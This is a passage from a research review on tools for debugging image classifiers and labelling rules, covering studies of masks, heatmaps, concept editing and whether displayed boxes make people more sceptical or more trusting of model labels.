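### Models that debug from intermediate output

A cleaner comparison comes from a study in which an AI model did the debugging. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, trained one model to judge whether a visual program was correct and point to the faulty part, and another to rewrite that part. They tested these models with and without a record of what each line of the program had produced. The table shows averages over six collections of questions and object-finding tasks:

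| Measure | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of whether a program was right | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| Faulty programs repaired | 30.7% | 31.8% |
| Final score on the tasks | 52.9 | 53.8 |

The final score was 51.6 without any debugging. Seeing the intermediate output made the models clearly better at noticing errors but barely better at repairing them. The difference was largest for counting questions, where the share of correct judgements rose from 56% to 72% while the share of successful repairs stayed at about 10%.

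The models received the record as text, without the picture. In one example, a program had to determine whether some skiers' jackets were the same colour. It found two colours but returned "yes", and the judging model could use this contradiction to identify the last line as wrong. If the program had misidentified a jacket's colour, the record might have contained no contradiction. People can compare the output with the picture, so their results could be quite different.

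Even a model that sees the picture can have trouble checking a box against it. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, asked a small vision-language model to draw a box around a described object. They then twice showed it the box in red on the picture and asked it to correct any error. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. The model's first box was correct 79.6% of the time. The researchers also trained two versions of the model to correct themselves. In the better version, accuracy fell from 79.4% for the first box to 73.9% for the last.

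One of the three boxes was correct in 82.0% of the pictures, but the model couldn't identify which one. Its confidence in a box correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with whether the box was correct. Even drawing the true box on the picture barely helped. A larger model might do better, but tool designers shouldn't assume that a model can check boxes for the user.

More specific feedback seems to help models with repairs. In *VTOS* (2026), a model improves programs for finding and outlining objects, using reports such as "masks over-shoot". One task, outlining diseased patches on plants, was measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas, here multiplied by 100. Lowering the detector's cut-off and removing boxes of implausible sizes raised the score from 32.90 to 38.10. After further changes, including adding the plant's name to the search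 phrase, the final program scored 39.38 on test pictures. Users could make the same repairs, but the reports came from comparisons with correct outlines, which users don't have when labelling new pictures. *VisualCoding* (2026) also uses intermediate checks and debugging images as feedback for improving visual programs.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tested a tool called ReasonDiag with 16 people, who used it to judge where a language model's written reasoning was wrong and why. One participant clicked on the answer to a 97-step calculation, and the tool highlighted the steps that the answer depended on. She followed them back to a mistake in borrowing that had led to impossible values. A labelling tool could similarly highlight the clause that accepted a picture and the boxes that satisfied that clause.

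### Concepts without a word

The repairs described so far mostly assume that the detector's vocabulary covers whatever the user considers important. Nushi and colleagues found a photograph for which no correction could produce a satisfactory caption, because the caption needed the word "guitar", which wasn't in the system's vocabulary.

*Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, by Newman, Wang and colleagues, gives some idea of which concepts people want to use. In the study, 75 people each labelled 20 photographs and explained every decision to a computer in their own words. The questions were whether a photograph showed a crossroads, a nightstand, somebody eating or something old. Of the 1,500 explanations, 26% mentioned objects or properties that weren't in the picture. This was more common when the answer was "no", as when a participant pointed out that the tables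 in a photograph were not beside a bed.

A detector's vocabulary may still include an object that is absent from the picture. Most detectors of everyday objects can recognise a bed, so a user could express this reason as "no bed".

Abstract concepts are a bigger problem for the vocabulary. Of the concepts people mentioned, 60% were concrete and visible, 7% were concrete but not visible, and 33% were abstract, such as "style" or "technology", with no obvious object to put a box around. About 19% of the relationships people described were also hard to read from boxes, because they depended on what something was for or what somebody was doing with it, such as using a fork to eat. The rest were about position, which boxes can at least approximate.

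People also rarely expressed their reasons as rules. Only about 15% of the explanations explicitly combined conditions with "and" or "or", and 40% never stated how the evidence supported the label. A rule editor can prompt users for these missing connections.

If the right word is unavailable, a user can combine other words. Newman and colleagues tried this with the five concepts that participants had mentioned most often for each label. For "nightstand", the best combination was "lamp and bed". They applied it to 108,077 photographs in which people had already named the objects, so an automatic detector could not have caused the errors. The rule picked out 873 photographs, but only 322 of them were labelled "nightstand", and it missed about a third of the photographs with that label. Some of the apparent mistakes were photographs of nightstands that people had labelled "table". For "old",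 the best combination was almost useless, with an F1 score of 0.08. It included "boat" because one of the 20 photographs showed an old boat.

Wang and colleagues warn that in some specialist fields, no existing vision model may be able to extract meaningful features. They suggest using older, handcrafted methods to describe low-level patterns in a picture, and RAPID could still learn a rule from those patterns. But a pathologist couldn't easily check such a rule, because its conditions would refer to visual patterns without familiar names. If the diagnosis depends on a rare type of cell, somebody would first have to supply a model that recognises it.

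## Do people train better models when they can see or redraw the regions?

When a model trains on pictures in which people have marked the main object, it gets much better at locating that object, but its labels improve less, and sometimes not at all. It is hard to tell from the studies how much seeing the regions helps, because the people who saw them usually also had extra training data or extra controls.

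### Teaching with a live mask

Some tools let people teach a classifier by holding objects up to a camera. The person enters a label, such as "cup", then clicks to record pictures of the cup from several angles. The camera also records everything else in view, so the model may learn to recognise something other than the cup. *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching* (Zhou, 2022) gives the example of two models that both recognised a cup with about 70% confidence. One model's heatmap highlighted the cup, while the other's highlighted the face of the person holding it.

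Zhou and Yatani (2022), in *Gesture-aware Interactive Machine Teaching with In-situ Object Annotations*, describe LookHere, a tool meant to prevent this. It draws a live red mask over the object the person is holding or pointing to. One network masks the person's arms and hands, and a second uses that mask and the camera picture to find the object's pixels. On test pictures, the second network's masks had an average IoU of 0.718 with masks drawn by people.

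When the user clicks, LookHere saves the mask along with the picture and its label. The classifier then learns to name the object and to draw its mask at the same time, by minimising

total error = classification error + λ × mask error

Zhou and Yatani set λ to 1, so that both errors count equally.

In their study, 12 people with no background in AI each taught models to recognise three objects of their choice, using 30 pictures per object. They did this once with LookHere and once with a plain version that had no masks. Afterwards they went back to the pictures from the plain version and marked the objects by hand, once with a tool that needs only a few clicks and once by drawing outlines. This produced four models per person:

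| | Plain version | LookHere | Plain, then clicks | Plain, then outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask visible while recording | No | Yes | No | No |
| Masks used in training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification accuracy | 84.7% | 82.4% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| IoU with the true object | 0.139 | 0.578 | 0.716 | 0.732 |
| Time | 67 s | 104 s | 1,197 s | 1,483 s |

Classification accuracy did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.712), but LookHere's IoU was significantly higher than the plain version's. LookHere's default setting, which blends the model's mask with a heatmap, raised IoU slightly further, to 0.605.

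The accuracy test may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Zhou and Yatani tested each model on pictures that the same person had recorded with the other tool, presumably in the same room. A model that relied on the background could still do well on those pictures. Masks should matter more when the test pictures show the cup in a different room.

### Seeing the mask or training on it

LookHere showed users the masks and also trained their models on them, so comparing it with the plain version doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the masks. The two versions with hand marking help separate these effects, because their models learned from the same pictures as the plain version, which people had recorded without seeing any masks. These models still had an IoU above 0.7, so training on masks is enough to explain the improvement in IoU.

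The IoU scores also favour models trained to produce masks. LookHere's model has a separate mask output, while the plain model only provides a heatmap. A model can produce a good mask of a cup and still use the background to classify the image.

The display may also have helped people by letting them record only pictures in which the mask fitted the object. That could explain why LookHere took 37 seconds longer than the plain version. To measure this benefit, researchers would need to test a version that shows the mask but leaves it out of training.

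Participants liked seeing the mask. With the plain version, P8 couldn't tell whether the computer had recognized what P8 was trying to teach. With LookHere, P12 could move an object until the mask covered it, and said this gave "a sense of control". But P4 complained that moving the object was the only way to correct a wrong mask, and wanted to click on the right region instead. When one woman pointed at something on her head, LookHere instead highlighted a clock on the wall behind her. Similarly, HEPHA's users could see a wrong box but couldn't correct it.

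Marking objects by hand gives users that control, but it took more than ten times as long as using LookHere. Six of the 12 participants described marking by hand as tedious.

### Redrawing the region that a classifier should use

People who build classifiers for a living also have trouble acting on heatmaps. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five of them for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. One had looked at heatmaps for his model's mistakes and found them "totally unreasonable", but he couldn't tell from them how to fix the model. He wanted a drawing tool to mark the regions the network should use.

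Sun and colleagues then built such a tool, DeepFuse. It groups pictures by the kinds of object that their heatmaps highlight, and the user marks each heatmap as reasonable or unreasonable. For each unreasonable one, DeepFuse uses an object detector called Mask R-CNN to suggest a better region, which the user can accept or redraw. DeepFuse then trains the network further, penalising both wrong labels and heatmaps that don't match the corrected regions.

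Twelve developers tested DeepFuse on a network that labelled people in photographs as male or female. To mislead the network, the researchers had added a green star to a third of the "male" training pictures. In the validation and test pictures, only the women had stars. The network mislabelled 77.6% of the women in the validation pictures, which suggests it had learned to treat the star as a sign of a man.

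The developers spent an average of about 25 minutes marking the validation pictures. The researchers retrained the network with their input, and the developers examined the results the next day. The comparison also included a network that had received further training without any user input:

| | Original network | Further training without user input | Further training with user input |
|---|---|---|---|
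| Accuracy | 47.6% | 79.0% | 82.95% |
| IoU of heatmap and person | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Reasonable heatmaps | 51.8% | 79.4% | 89.55% |

Of DeepFuse's 35-percentage-point gain in accuracy between the first and last columns, 31 points came from further training without user input. The corrected regions added about four points, or roughly 20 more of the 500 test pictures classified correctly. They had a bigger effect on where the network focused, accounting for about half of the total increase in IoU.

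Sun and colleagues report that the extra gain in accuracy was highly significant (*p* < 0.00001). However, their test seems to compare the 12 developers' networks with one other network counted 12 times. All 12 beat that network, but it's unclear how much its accuracy would have varied if the researchers had retrained it.

It's also unclear how much the developers contributed. Mask R-CNN had already suggested regions around the people in the photographs, and the study didn't include a network trained on those suggestions without human corrections. If the suggestions were usually good, most of the four points may have come from the detector.

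Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the networks stopped using the star. The developers marked pictures in which only women had stars, and the test pictures followed the same pattern, so a network trained on the marked pictures could have become more accurate by learning that a star means a woman. The higher IoU is some evidence against this, but testing the networks on pictures without stars would have been a clearer check.

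Six of the 12 developers worried that people redrawing regions would disagree about which region was right, and some found it hard to draw curves or mark regions near the edge of a picture. *Explaining by answering yes or no* offers a simpler alternative.

In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024), crowd workers look at a heatmap and say whether it highlights something relevant, such as the bird in a picture of a bird. Two workers judge each heatmap, and the training method ignores any they disagree on. This is much quicker than drawing, although a "no" doesn't show which part of the image the model should have used.

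### Choosing where a model looks in one picture

Users can also redirect a model without retraining it. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this with a bird classifier that compares small patches of a new picture with patches of similar training pictures. Their tool, CHM-Corr++, divides the picture into a 7-by-7 grid and lets the user choose which squares the classifier compares. In one example, the classifier used only squares on a cardinal's body and mislabelled it as a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, the classifier labelled the bird correctly.

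The study involved 18 machine-learning experts, mostly graduate students. They saw the classifier's label with an explanation, which consisted of five training pictures and the matching patches, and decided whether to accept the label. Half of the labels were wrong. In 560 of the 1,400 decisions the explanation was fixed, and in the other 840 people could choose new squares and see how the label and explanation changed. The table shows how often they judged the original label correctly:

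| Original label | Fixed explanation | Adjustable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |

The overall difference was not significant. The experts submitted their decisions in 70 batches of 20. If the batches were independent and the reported spread is the spread across batches, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the adjustable version runs from about 5 points worse to 6 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

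Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. First, most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the picture, so the classifier was already using the right part of it. Choosing squares might help more in cluttered scenes. Second, the classifier was often too weak to identify the bird correctly even when people chose useful squares.

The classifier's response also seems to have affected people's judgements. When its original label was wrong, people judged it correctly 65.43% of the time if it switched to the right species after they chose new squares, but only 52.55% of the time if it kept the same label. People may have taken a stable label as a sign that the classifier was right, but a classifier can make the same mistake whichever squares it is given.

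### Correcting named concepts

By choosing a region, a user can show a model where to look but not what to look for there. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced, work in two stages and let a user correct a named concept instead, such as "striped chest". Papers about these models often report large benefits from "human intervention", but many of the tests involve no human users.

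*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for a picture and chooses a label from the caption alone. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, but the test covered only the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong. The added concept also always came from the correct class, so whoever chose it already needed to know the answer.

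*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a more demanding test, which corrected concepts using labels of what was visible in each picture. Mild corrections gave the best balance between fixing wrong predictions and preserving correct ones. In one example that a person could easily fix, a model labelled a picture "barbershop" because it had detected a barbershop sign that wasn't there. Deleting that concept corrected the label.

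Real users are less consistent than these tests assume. Furby and colleagues asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose skin conditions in ten pictures each, with help from a concept bottleneck model. Five never changed a concept. The other seven made 93 changes, of which only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. In the researchers' blackjack study, 29 of 243 changes altered the suggested move.

Furby and colleagues classified about half of the clinicians' changes and two-thirds of the blackjack players' changes as adjustments rather than straightforward corrections. Participants moved a slider part of the way, for example, or changed the same concept repeatedly. People may do this because they are unsure or want to find out how the model works. The researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy on the tasks across the two studies.

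Bogani and colleagues separated seeing concepts from editing them in two larger studies. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with only the model's label, and 83% with the label and its concepts. Being able to edit the concepts made no further difference. In the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both that editing can help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actually use the controls. The last condition needs some caution because people who choose to edit may also be more careful in general.

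A user can also combine a concept with a region. In the system described in *Show and Tell* (2025), the user marks part of a picture to see which concepts the model recognises there, and can then raise or lower one of them in that region alone:

new strength = old strength + β × *I*

Here *I* is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. A positive β strengthens the concept and a negative β weakens it. If the model mistook a whisk for a microphone, a user could weaken "microphone" around the whisk without affecting a real microphone elsewhere in the picture.

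### Removing a misleading concept

For a lasting repair, the user has to change the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to flag concepts that a model shouldn't use. Some models classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds in pictures where the background was a misleading clue. Others classified cats and dogs, where the misleading clue was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. For each task, the students examined one model whose concepts were small patches of training pictures and another whose concepts were words.

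The researchers measured "worst-group accuracy", which is a model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handles worst. For a model that relies on backgrounds, this might be waterbirds on land. The table compares the original models with three repairs:

| Task and type of concept | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, patches | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
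| Cats and dogs, patches | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Birds, words | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Cats and dogs, words | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the flagged concepts helped the patch models a little but made the word models much worse. The word models used far fewer concepts, so they had fewer left to rely on. Ordinary retraining often brought the problem back in another form. In one case, "forest" and "tree" disappeared from the main concepts for landbirds, but "bamboo" replaced them. A HEPHA user who removes a clause without banning it runs a similar risk.

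CBDebug, the researchers' own method, changes the training data so that the misleading concepts are less useful. It first measures how strongly each flagged concept appears in each training picture. Then it shuffles the labels to create a second set of data, in which backgrounds no longer go with particular birds. A small model learns to distinguish the original data from the shuffled data and estimates the probability *q* that an example comes from the shuffled set. Each picture gets the weight

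weight = *q* / (1 − *q*)

A picture of a waterbird over water is typical of the original data, so its *q* might be 0.2 and its weight 0.25. A picture of a waterbird on land is more typical of the shuffled data, so its *q* might be 0.8 and its weight 4. The second picture would count 16 times as much as the first in training. CBDebug also adds flagged concepts to some low-weight pictures without changing their labels, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird over water.

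CBDebug had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four versions in every row, although the results varied a lot for the word model on birds. CBDebug and ordinary retraining started from the same flagged concepts, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of the repair method. How the system uses people's feedback may matter more than what people do with a display.

The study provides less evidence about whether people can find misleading concepts on their own. The instructions explained that models can learn shortcuts, gave the example of recognising wolves by snow, and asked participants to look for similar problems. Pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of the patches for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, but on only 51.4% and 44.8% of the words. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, flag the words. Using its choices, CBDebug reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on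 cats and dogs, close to the results with the students' choices. A language model may therefore be able to do some of this work when the concepts have names.

### Fixing an error without finding its cause

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, let people adjust the inside of an ordinary network. They split the internal signals of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text, into components that respond to recognisable things, such as women or written words. Their tool ranks the components by their influence on a prediction and shows example pictures for each one. A slider then changes a component's strength:

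new strength = old strength × (1 + *m*)

Setting *m* to −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it alone and 1 doubles it.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers each worked on two problems. In the first, words written over a picture caused CLIP to misidentify what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman made CLIP predict a lower-status job. For each problem, participants examined the components first without sliders and then with them.

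All eight participants corrected both errors, taking an average of 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. But only six identified the component responsible for the first error, and seven the one responsible for the second. P7 fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without realising that the written words were the problem, so couldn't have predicted which other pictures would go wrong in the same way.

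Because every participant succeeded, the study can't show whether this tool works better than another. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the causes were easy to see in the pictures. Participant P3 wanted a problem that was too hard to solve without the tool. The tool also displayed the correct label beside each picture, so participants didn't have to spot wrong predictions themselves. The sliders always came second, so participants had time to study the problem before they could change anything.

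The corrections applied only to the pictures on screen. P1 insisted that a good correction should also work on other collections, and three participants worried that changing one component would affect others. P8 suggested adding a score for the model's overall performance so users could decide whether fixing one picture was worth the effects elsewhere. HEPHA's preview already offers something similar for edited rules.

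## Do displayed regions help people notice wrong labels, or make them too trusting?

Displayed regions can make people more sceptical or more trusting. In the best-controlled test, boxes on photographs of birds led people to reject more of the wrong labels, but also more of the right ones. In an experiment with chest X-rays, boxes made doctors quicker to accept a computer's advice, even when it was wrong.

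### Counting right and wrong labels separately

Suppose people check 100 labels, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. A new display makes them more willing to accept labels of both kinds:

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

The total is the same, but people now let through 25 wrong labels instead of 15. A study that reported only the total would not show that increase.

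The total also depends on how many of the labels are wrong. If 90 of the 100 were right and people behaved the same way, they would make 70 correct decisions without the display and 86 with it. The display would seem to help a lot, even though people would catch only half the errors instead of 70%.

The share of right labels people accept minus the share of wrong labels they accept measures how well they tell the two apart. Here the difference is 40 points both with the display (90% minus 50%) and without it (70% minus 30%). The display leads people to accept more labels, both right and wrong, without making them better at telling which are which.

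### The same photographs with and without boxes

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested the effect of boxes by hiding them from some people. Their classifier was the forerunner of CHM-Corr++, the tool that let people choose which squares of a picture to compare. The classifier finds training photographs that resemble the new picture, ranks them by how similar their best-matching patches are, and picks the most common label among the top 20.

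The explanation showed up to five training photographs of the predicted species. Boxes marked the five patches in each photograph that the classifier had matched with patches in the new picture. Other participants saw the same photographs without the boxes. About 60 lay people used each display, and each judged 30 labels, about half of them wrong.

The paper reports overall accuracy and how often people rejected a label. Because half of the sampled labels were wrong, these two figures are enough to work out the rest:

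wrong labels rejected = accuracy + rejection rate − 50%

right labels accepted = accuracy − rejection rate + 50%

For example, people who saw boxes from the classifier CHM-Corr had an accuracy of 69.72% and rejected 33.73% of the labels, so they rejected 53.45% of the wrong ones. The table also includes EMD-Corr, which matches patches in a different way:

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy |
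|---|---|---|---|
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 93% | 39% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 86% | 53% | 69.7% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 93% | 35% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 85% | 50% | 67.6% |

The boxes significantly improved accuracy with both classifiers. People became better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and they became more sceptical in general rather than over-reliant.

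If people behaved as they did in the experiment, the boxes would increase the number of correct decisions only when more than about 31% of the classifier's labels were wrong. CHM-Corr labelled 83% of the test birds correctly, so 1,000 of its labels would include about 167 wrong ones. The boxes would help people catch 89 of these instead of 65, but people would also reject 117 right labels instead of 61, so their correct decisions would fall from 837 to 805.

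This may still be worthwhile for debugging, because checking a correct label again takes only a little time, whereas an unnoticed error stays in the collection. The calculation assumes that people would be equally suspicious of a classifier that was usually right, which may not be true.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people lost confidence when they saw boxes on the background or on uninformative parts of a bird. When most people rejected a correct label, a distinctive feature, such as the stripes on a field sparrow's belly, was often hidden in the photograph.

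The boxes made no significant difference in a second experiment with ImageNet, a collection of photographs mostly of familiar animals and objects. People using CHM-Corr were 77.2% accurate with boxes and 77.6% accurate without them. Most people can tell whether a picture shows a toaster without help, so boxes probably help more when the labels are unfamiliar.

These boxes marked matching patches and didn't name any objects. Checking whether a box labelled "cabinet" contains a cabinet is easier than judging whether two patches of feathers match, so boxes in a labelling tool might help people more or cause fewer false alarms. The experiment also tested only whether people noticed errors, not whether they could find the causes or fix them.

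### Heatmaps and similar examples

A year earlier, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had compared heatmaps with example pictures in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). They asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a classifier's labels for ImageNet pictures or for pictures of dogs of 120 breeds. Everybody saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some people saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of these displays:

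- **Grad-CAM:** the kind of heatmap that weights a network's feature maps.
- **Extremal Perturbation:** a heatmap made by searching for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score.
- **Prominent object:** a highlight over the most noticeable object, made by a program that knew nothing about the classifier.
- **Similar examples:** the three training pictures with the predicted label that most resembled the new picture.

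A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers caused by making tiny changes to the pictures.

| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The prominent-object highlight is a useful control because it contains no information about the classifier. Neither heatmap was significantly better than this highlight on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation was significantly worse on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. In a labelling tool, a single box around the main object would have the same weakness. To judge a label, a user needs to see the objects that distinguish it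 from other labels.

More precise highlighting didn't help much either. The researchers compared each heatmap's overlap (IoU) with a hand-drawn box around the object to how often users judged the label correctly. The correlation was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases. The comparison covered only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether more precise highlighting helps people catch errors.

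On dog pictures, people who saw similar examples did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. A wrong label was often a breed that looked almost the same as the correct one, so the examples seemed to confirm it. With the altered dog pictures, explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels.

The ranking changed when the researchers made the mix of pictures more realistic by leaving out the altered ones and weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original collection. People shown similar examples then scored 82.9% on dogs, better than with any other display. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score was right 81.1% of the time. The similar-examples display was among the worst before these adjustments, so a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of wrong labels in the test.

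The choice of examples also matters. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), by Ford and Keane, compares two ways of choosing them. The 98 participants, all native English speakers, checked a network's labels for handwritten digits in the Kannada script of southern India. Each person judged 18 right and 18 wrong labels with the help of three examples of the predicted digit.

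One group saw the examples most similar to the new digit according to the network, while the other saw examples more typical of the predicted digit. To find the typical examples, the researchers made a median image of each digit, pixel by pixel, and chose training examples close to it in the regions the network relied on.

People rated how correct each label was on a five-point scale:

| | Most similar examples | Typical examples |
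|---|---|---|
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Time per label | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

In Ford and Keane's study of digit images, typical examples made people more doubtful of wrong labels without making them doubt the right ones. This makes sense because the most similar example is the one that makes a wrong label look most plausible. A labelling tool could likewise show some typical conference rooms next to a doubtful one. But the digits were clean and centred, and the study didn't test a group without examples, so the benefit for cluttered photographs is uncertain.

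### Can people tell from an explanation whether a prediction is right?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with *HIVE*, a standard set of tasks for comparing visual explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with an explanation of the classifier's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the name of the predicted species so people had to rely on the explanation.

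Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, used heatmaps. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare regions of the new picture with stored patches from training pictures.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18 points |
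| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 20 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3 points |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM and ProtoTree, they could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes or has just heard.

However, the results don't show that explanations made people more trusting, because every group saw them. Some people may simply say yes when they are unsure. A group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden.

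In another task, people saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird pictures, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about as often as by guessing. The heatmaps seem to have led people towards the classifier's choice, which is little help to someone trying to correct its mistakes.

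*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. It also criticises HIVE for inaccurately presenting the methods that use stored patches, for example by hiding the scores that show how strongly each patch matched. These objections are fair for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but matter less for the heatmaps.

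People also rated the similarity of the patches that ProtoTree had compared, and their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). Someone who disagrees with a match can't easily tell whether the classifier made a mistake or measures similarity differently. Named boxes mostly avoid this problem.

### Images can hide a bad explanation

People can often judge a label from the picture alone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that this makes images a poor test of explanations, because human intuition can compensate for bad ones. The heatmap study fits their argument, since people often made the right decision even when the heatmap largely missed the object.

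Baer and colleagues therefore used line graphs with no everyday meaning. Each graph belonged to one of two classes, depending on whether it had a particular peak or a particular valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the important one hard to find, but a coloured band showed where to look. They then moved the band so that only part of it covered the right place.

The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs, with feedback, and then predicted how a simulated AI would classify 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

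| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The fall from the 100% group to the 85% group was not statistically significant, but the study couldn't rule out a meaningful effect. With 70% or less of the band in the right place, people did little better than chance. Their sense of understanding fell much less than their ability to use the explanation. The share who said they understood how the AI worked was 59% when the band was fully correct, 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group.

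Even among the 51 people who had a correct band, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the graphs correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the feature that mattered.

People's ability to compensate for misplaced regions is partly an advantage for a labelling tool, but it helps much less with a mask on an image of an eye than with a box on a photograph of a kitchen. Good results with everyday photographs may therefore understate the harm that misplaced regions would do in specialist work. Baer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds.

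Even an accurate explanation can distract people from a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple mathematical model. People who could see how the model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes than people who saw only its answers. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload. A photograph covered with boxes, next to a rule with ten clauses, could easily cause the same problem.

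### Boxes on medical images

One experiment with 220 doctors in the United States used boxes that resemble those in a labelling tool. Of these doctors, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays and received advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

Some doctors saw boxes around the regions that supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

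| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | About 76% | About 71% |

The boxes raised overall accuracy by about five points, entirely because doctors made better use of correct advice. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either display. The small difference between the displays in these cases was not significant, but each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

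The clearest warning sign of over-reliance was the doctors' speed. Those who saw boxes considered the advice for about 19 seconds, while the others took about 23. They were also quicker to match their diagnosis to the advice, including when the advice was wrong. But they didn't rate the advice as more useful or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so the boxes seem to have influenced them without their noticing.

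The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes to support each piece of advice, but a labelling tool that displays everything its detector found will also show objects that count against the label. Seeing those objects might make people less trusting.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from a system that either explained its output or didn't. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of diseased cases and the share of healthy cases they identified correctly, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without.

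Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations didn't help radiologists find more of it. The improvement must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays, where the share of correct decisions works out at about 77% with explanations and 68% without.

Marked regions can also help people notice one kind of error but not another. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several types of explanation from a system that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One type let them check individual lesions and notice mistakes, but didn't let them judge the logic the system used to choose a stage. A labelling tool that shows detections but not its rule has the same limitation.

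### Showing passengers what a car detects

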